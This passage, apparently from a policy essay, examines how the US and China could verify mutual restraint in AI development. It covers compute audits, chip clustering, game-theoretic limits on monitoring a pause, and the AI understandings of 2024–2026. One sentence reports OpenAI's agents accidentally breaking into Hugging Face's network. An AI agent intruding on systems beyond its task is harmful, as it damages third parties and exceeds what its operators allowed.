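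The main method for checking resembles a financial audit. The operator of a data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips run, and inspectors repeat parts of some jobs in another data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the register is probably accurate. Inspectors then compare the chip-hours used by verified jobs with the total available. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified jobs account for 7 million, the operator can have hidden at most 200,000 chip-hours of training, which inspectors can compare with what a forbidden run would need.

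But repeating a job requires its code and data, which labs least want to reveal. Harack and colleagues propose that, for everything it runs, each data centre issue a "cryptographic commitment", a short string that can later prove a file is unchanged without revealing its contents. The operator would then send the encrypted files to a neutral data centre that the two countries had built and secured together. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the commitments, run the tests, and release only the verdict. Some advanced chips can already keep data secret during processing, but both studies leave it uncertain whether this protection could withstand a determined government.

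A cruder method that avoids the code altogether would have operators divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Training a large model across many groups would then be impractically slow, but each group could still run a model that answers text questions. Inspectors would need to check only cables and cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the most effective options if governments need something soon. It could also hamper legitimate work on images and video, and a new training method might defeat it. Measuring electricity use would be much easier to fool, since a cheat could disguise training as ordinary use by running the training perhaps 20 percent slower.

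In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, expecting verification to remain limited even after five years.

Prototypes of some of the equipment now exist. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a system the firm is building to repeat jobs on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site where Lucid Computing lets a government-funded team try to defeat such tools and publish the failures. Both companies have an interest in sounding optimistic. Even if their tools work, they would still have to be extended from a few racks in a friendly laboratory to every large data centre in two rival countries.

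### People inside the labs

Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators inside AI companies, who could see things that cameras would miss, such as whether Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model in its own capabilities research. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, because they can test almost any claim a company makes. Harack and colleagues agree that governments could set up such schemes quickly, but think them too unreliable, and too risky for the host's secrets, to support an agreement on their own.

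Nuclear regulation offers a partial answer to Karpf's worry that evaluators would end up wanting jobs at the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants and moves them on after at most seven years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) suggests using the same model for AI companies.

Domestic inspections would not solve the international problem, because Beijing has no reason to take an American inspector's word about an American company, and neither government is likely to admit the other's citizens to its best labs. Whistleblowers are also easier to find in the United States than in China. California protects them, whereas a Chinese engineer who told Americans about a secret training run would risk a spying charge. The Soviet germ-weapons programme ran for 16 years before a senior scientist defected and described it.

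### How long checks could hold a pause together

*Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how long monitoring could sustain a pause. In its main example, the rival is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly restarted when the pause began. Because the paper assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, a secret programme that began a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would need 5.7.

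The payoffs have the same order as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both hold back and 1.0 if both race. A country that races undetected gets 3.2, and one that holds back while the other races gets 0.6. Let *m* be the amount of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme. The chance that they find it within *w* months, the time the rival needs to catch up, is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If they do, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

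(chance of discovery × 1.0) + (chance of escape × 3.2) ≤ 2.5

The chance of discovery must therefore be at least 32 percent, which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so *m* can't exceed about 0.056. Both conditions can be met only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months. In the example, it falls below that after 18.9 months, though Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

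Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling that cost prevents an agreement from starting. If a country needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement can last only 10.9 months. Requiring both countries to do equal amounts of safety research, and verifying that research too, raises the limit to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

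The paper's payoffs are illustrative, so its dates mean little by themselves. The direction of the result is more believable, but two omissions suggest that real agreements would be more fragile. First, a 32 percent chance of discovery deters a government that weighs average outcomes, but it leaves a 68 percent chance that a rival's secret programme succeeds. A government that expects AI to determine the balance of power this century wouldn't accept that risk. Second, the model includes the financial cost of monitoring but leaves out the danger of revealing sensitive information to the other side, which Coe and Vaynman think prevents most deals.

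Closely matched rivals have less time to react. A rival six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement to start at the paper's baseline cost. Verification becomes harder as Chinese companies close the gap and get more chips, although a smaller lead might also make Beijing more willing to sign an agreement.

The paper's model leaves out domestic pressure, but it can be added. Suppose pressure at home lowers each government's payoff from racing by 0.3, so that racing alone is worth 2.9 and racing together 0.7. The catch-up time that the agreement needs falls from 6.9 months to 3.0, so the agreement would last much longer. If governments can hide a secret programme from their own citizens too, cheating is again worth 3.2, and the agreement needs 4.9 months. Moderate domestic pressure can therefore partly replace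 inspectors. But if pressure lowers the payoff from racing by more than 0.4, a government that discovered cheating would do better to keep holding back than to restart. Its rival would know that, so monitoring would no longer deter cheating.

### What governments could lose by waiting

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, asks what governments could lose the ability to check before they start checking. *The Closing Window* assumes a treaty that bans training runs above a set amount of computing power, and looks for developments that would defeat the treaty.

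Better training methods would weaken a fixed limit on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today, California's threshold, would need between about 2 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 next year, so the limit would soon permit the models it was meant to stop. Companies are also learning to train one model across several sites, which would let either side cheat by using many small data centres that nobody inspects.

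Checking would also be harder once a dangerous model exists. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The files of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. If the model could do AI research, its owner could keep making progress without a large training run, so inspectors would have to monitor how companies use models as well as how they train them.

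Barnett considers most of these technical changes difficult or almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspectors can change its mind, as the Soviet Union did before the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. Public pressure might therefore persuade governments to seek an agreement only after they had lost the means of checking it. Barnett admits that nobody knows when it will be too late, and so recommends acting early. That argument could be made at any date, but chip tracking costs much less than a pause and commits nobody to one.

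Local opposition to data centres could help or hurt mutual restraint. Inspectors would find it easiest to monitor a few enormous sites. Towns that refuse those sites limit the growth in computing power that makes a pause unstable, but they may also push companies to build many smaller sites or move abroad.

### Reassurance without inspectors

A government can also try to reassure a rival by making sacrifices that an insincere government would avoid. Patell and Guest (2026) explore this approach in *Demonstrating Restraint*, but for a narrower promise than slowing AI development. By "restraint" they mean that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could.

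Patell and Guest find that making a sacrifice in advance would convince nobody, because an aggressive government would make it too, wait until it was strong enough and then attack. Attaching a penalty to breaking a promise works better, but somebody has to impose it. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the United States gained by it. Their suggestions include a law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force, which would at least make it harder to break the promise quietly.

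A country could avoid some of these problems by putting up a deposit that it loses if it breaks its word. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest concede that Washington is very unlikely to agree to this today. Any deposit might also seem too small to matter to a government that expected AI to make it vastly richer.

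These distinctions help in judging domestic limits on AI. Anthropic's training delay is a one-time sacrifice, and it gives Beijing no evidence of what Anthropic will do after January. A state law is better evidence because repealing it takes a public vote. But even with such a law, a rival can't know who will govern the country when AI becomes much more powerful.

### Who would have to let the inspectors in

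Domestic politics also affects how much checking an agreement includes. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. On this account, Washington and Moscow's doubts about each other in 1987 probably helped produce the INF Treaty and its inspectors.

Some checks would need no new American law. Companies can invite evaluators in, and the president could probably exchange information with Beijing about where the largest data centres are. Barnett recommends this exchange as a first step, and it would reveal little that satellite images and planning records don't already show.

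Congress would have to pass a law to make audits of the companies compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a 269-page bill that would make frontier developers hire auditors licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its audit rules are stronger than Illinois's, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports the bill, says the auditors would report to the centre at least twice a year, and a state or federal attorney general could go to court over a product the auditors found too dangerous to release. Johnson, the Republican Speaker, had also said he favoured independent auditors, so audits may be the kind of monitoring that divides the parties least.

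Letting foreign inspectors into private data centres would almost certainly require a treaty or a new law. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. The American chemical industry supported it, and the Senate approved it in 1997. Congress then passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. An AI treaty would probably come with similar exceptions, and a country that cheated would use them to hide its training.

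The main obstacle to inspections might be the military and intelligence agencies rather than the AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the employees' call for tools to pace AI, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman has talked with the White House about building them. The Pentagon and the US intelligence agencies have more to hide, and they could probably find the 34 senators needed to block a treaty. In China, the army and the Ministry of State Security could probably block inspections in private. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from military sites now, so that later inspections would be less threatening.

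China has given way on foreign inspection before. For more than a decade it cited state secrets in refusing to let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress voted to expel those companies from American exchanges if the refusal continued, and in 2022 China let the inspectors examine the files in Hong Kong. It relented because Chinese companies stood to lose their American listings and Congress had made the threat believable.

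Nuclear inspections suggest how checks built for domestic regulators could also serve foreign governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires governments to keep accounts of their nuclear material, and its inspectors then check them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one for use on AI. American audits and Chinese security assessments could supply the national half of such a system, but they would first have to measure something the rival cares about. China's assessments mostly test what a model will say to the public, and American audits would test whether a company manages its risks. Neither counts the chip-hours a lab uses for training.

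## Did domestic pressure shape the US–China agreements of 2024 to 2026?

Between November 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders reached four understandings about AI. None is a treaty, gives either country the right to inspect the other, or limits how fast anyone may train a model. They are still the best direct test of whether domestic pressure has helped the two governments practice mutual restraint.

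### Nuclear decisions, November 2024

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the promise in their accounts of the meeting, in similar wording. These statements aren't legally binding, and compliance would be hard to verify because launch procedures are among a nuclear power's most closely guarded secrets.

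The promise did not change American nuclear policy, which had required a human "in the loop" since 2022. Britain and France had made similar commitments, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to follow. China had not made this commitment before. It had also suspended arms-control talks with the United States in July over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so the statement was a small exception to the freeze in talks.

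Hardly any Americans had campaigned for the Lima agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. Senator Ed Markey and a few colleagues had introduced a bill in 2023 to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons, and Congress wrote a similar principle into a defence law a month after Lima. Biden had about nine weeks left in office and would not face another election. Experts probably had more influence than voters. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University had held unofficial talks on military AI since 2019, much like the Cold War contacts between scientists that Evangelista traced.

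### Beijing, May 2026

Soon after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, asked specialists what the visit had achieved. Their answers, published as *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, described new channels for consultation on trade and investment, and an AI safety "protocol" that the two governments were only discussing.

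Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society thought much of the momentum came from Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or a pretext for denying China access. They then worried that American companies would build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems exposed. Lee thought this gave Beijing a reason to support rules on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and communication in a crisis. She also expected Beijing to keep speeding up work on its own AI agents.

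The intended talks took place. On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that officials had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under the trade mechanism, but Biden's officials had already met Chinese counterparts in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024.

The talks also went ahead even though Washington hadn't met the terms on auditing American companies that a Chinese state-television account posted on 30 August. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the post ruled out only "substantive" discussions until those terms were met. The post also called for the two sides to decide together how to distinguish real security threats from technological competition. Washington adopted no new audit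 rules in the next three weeks, so either Beijing dropped the condition or it didn't regard the September exchange as substantive.

### Washington, September 2026

On the morning of his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Two days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

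The Chinese and American texts nearly match. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an agreement "on the establishment" of a China–US AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), says the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange "by" November, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

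The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. If the two governments can't agree on a name for the subject, they will find it harder to define an "incident" that one must report to the other.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave reporters a broader account. He said the two leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and had noted that the countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other" (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). The second remark is presumably a complaint about American chip controls.

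The incident channel is the most useful of the four understandings, and the only one that either side can easily test, by using it. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Washington could tell Beijing that no government had ordered the attack. But Washington would have to know about the incident first, and the American AI laws that require companies to report such incidents are state laws. In this case, domestic rules do support an international arrangement, although nobody seems to have passed them for that purpose.

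The channel can carry a warning after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't restrain either country. It gives neither side information about what the other is training, so it would barely raise their confidence that the other was holding back. A channel also works only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. The two militaries promised in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

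It isn't clear what happened to the November exchange. Yonhap, in a report carried by The Korea Times, took the phrase to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. China's account of that meeting doesn't mention a separate session of the dialogue.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent describes this agreement in three ways:

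- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are quite different promises. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then picked its own targets, that would satisfy the last version, because a human launched the operation, but it would break the first if choosing a target counts as a military decision. American policy already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't always mean a person approving each shot. The first version would therefore probably require the Pentagon to change something, and the last would not.

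The Chinese account doesn't contain any of them. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It doesn't mention weapons. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's version. The two leaders may well have agreed on something in private, but nobody can accuse Beijing of breaking a promise if it hasn't published one.

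No one could check compliance either, because a weapon that waits for a human can look identical from outside to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Harack and colleagues' pessimism about verifying limits on AI in weapons applies here.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he added that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

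Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The United States made this change by itself, although the Chinese post in August had called for both sides to draw the line between security and competition together.

### What each agreement owed to pressure at home

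| Understanding | Who at home wanted it | Approval needed | Cost to either side | Likely without public pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions, 2024 | A few legislators and arms-control experts | None | Nothing for Washington, a change of stance for Beijing | Almost certainly |
| AI talks, May 2026 | Officials worried about cyberattacks, safety researchers | None | Officials' time | Probably |
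| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Much the same people | None | Some embarrassment when something goes wrong | Probably |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Arms-control campaigners, and most of the public in a general way | None | Depends on which of Bessent's versions is right | Probably |

The approval column shows that Trump and Xi did not need a vote for any of these agreements, so no protest movement, union or state legislature had a chance to make one possible or prevent it. This is a problem for the thesis, which relies on Putnam's idea of ratification at home. Voters could still have influenced Trump informally if he expected them to reward him for an agreement.

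The content of the four understandings doesn't support the idea that domestic pressure shaped them either. Americans who want AI to slow down have asked for fewer data centres, protection for jobs, independent audits and more caution in releasing models, and the understandings cover none of these.

Domestic pressure does seem to have shaped other parts of the same summits. In September, when high energy prices were worrying voters before the midterms, Trump urged Xi to increase China's output of refined petroleum, and China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. In Shenzhen he asked Xi to "do more for our farmers". George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that a farm deal could help Trump politically after the Republican losses, particularly in agricultural states (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,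 tech disputes linger*). When domestic pressure affects negotiations, it seems to produce specific quantities and dates, as in the coal purchases, or at least a request on somebody's behalf, and the AI items include none of these.

The comparison with farmers is a little unfair to AI campaigners. Farmers want something from China, so Trump can please them by asking Xi for it. People who want slower AI mostly want Trump to restrict American companies, which is harder for him to do and isn't something Xi can give him.

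The best evidence for the thesis is a change in Trump's language. In September he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. Sixteen days after the midterm votes against data centres, he said that minimum guardrails were a good idea. Bessent also listed the military understanding among the main achievements of the trip, which suggests that the administration expected Americans to like it. The AP-NORC poll's finding on human control gave it reason to expect this. Public opinion may explain why Bessent advertised the understanding on television, even if it doesn't explain why the leaders reached it. But Trump had also approved the incident channel within two days of saying he wanted nothing to change, so his words are a poor guide to what he will accept.

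Domestic pressure is easier to see where it obstructed agreement. Paul Triolo, another Asia Society specialist, told DigiChina that a stronger détente would be impossible unless both presidents could restrain hardliners at home. In Washington, the new chip controls came during a scandal over alleged Chinese spying that had led Nvidia's chief executive to resign. The Star's *Trump eyes China after brief Manila stop, seeking chemistry with Xi* (2026) reported a rift in Trump's cabinet over China policy, and Bessent had to play down his differences over chips with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

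China has a similar split. Washington has allowed Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, and China's leading AI firms want the computing power, but Beijing has held up the purchases. Lee attributes the delay to a dispute between security officials, who fear dependence on American technology, and officials who want faster development. In November, Bessent still saw few orders. The delay slows Chinese AI somewhat, but the officials responsible are seeking self-reliance rather than restraint.

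### Four other explanations

The summer's AI incidents explain the September agreement better than public pressure does. Two months after the July attack on Hugging Face, the two governments set up a channel for AI incidents, which closely suits that kind of problem. Mythos had a similar influence in May, before the employees' letter, most of the state action against data centres and the autumn's polls on the pace of AI. The two causes can't be completely separated, because the incidents also frightened the public and led California to sue OpenAI. But officials in both capitals would have had reason to worry about the incidents even if no voter had noticed them.

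Fear of other attackers is nearly as good an explanation. Criminals and terrorists threaten both countries, and Wang's phrase about preventing misuse and abuse covers them. Cooperation against them is easier because neither government has to slow its own AI, but the two disagree about who the attackers are. Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

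Trade bargaining explains the timing and setting of the AI talks. The first AI dialogue under Trump took place inside trade talks, with Treasury Secretary Bessent as the administration's main public voice on it. Xinhua listed AI seventh of eight results, after counter-narcotics. Leaders who meet this often need things to announce, and a new channel is easy to agree on. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts thought that the working groups might stop disputes from escalating. Trade can't explain why the channel deals with incidents rather than, say, technical standards. Because the AI talks are tied to trade, a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt them, as the quarrel over Taiwan interrupted arms-control talks in 2024.

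The leaders' own interests are the hardest explanation to test. Trump plainly enjoys dealing with Xi and told him in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. Xi had been calling for AI to stay under human control well before the summit, and the phrase suits the Party's wider desire for control. A joint statement about AI also presents China as America's equal, which Beijing values for its own sake. These interests would encourage both men to make announcements, but they give neither a reason to accept burdensome limits.

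These explanations can all be true, and together they leave little for domestic pressure to explain. Two of the four understandings, on nuclear and military decisions, count as restraint on deployment if each government means what it says. Neither government can tell whether the other is complying, so this would be parallel restraint, much as Sheehan predicts.

### Is this a beginning?

People who see an opening don't claim the agreements achieve much yet. Triolo thought Mythos made guardrails, crisis channels and cooperation on cyber defence necessary, and that Washington should at least consider sharing some protection with China instead of relying on more export controls. The Center for American Progress wants the official talks to cover the pacing of AI development.

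McGuire favors tightening chip controls before expecting much from AI talks with China. Washington tightened them in November, and Beijing still discussed AI three days later. This is evidence against the fear that pressure on chips would end the talks. It doesn't show that such pressure makes China more willing to accept limits, since Xi accepted none.

The Cold War offers some support to the optimists. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline because the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. No mass movement had demanded it, and the Senate didn't vote on it. Five weeks later the two governments finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty. But the missile crisis was behind both agreements, and negotiators had already spent nearly five years on a test ban, with draft texts and a public that knew what it wanted. Washington and Beijing have an incident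 channel, but neither has publicly offered the other any limit on its own frontier AI development.

CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip controls, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test the relationship. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. There they will probably have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027.
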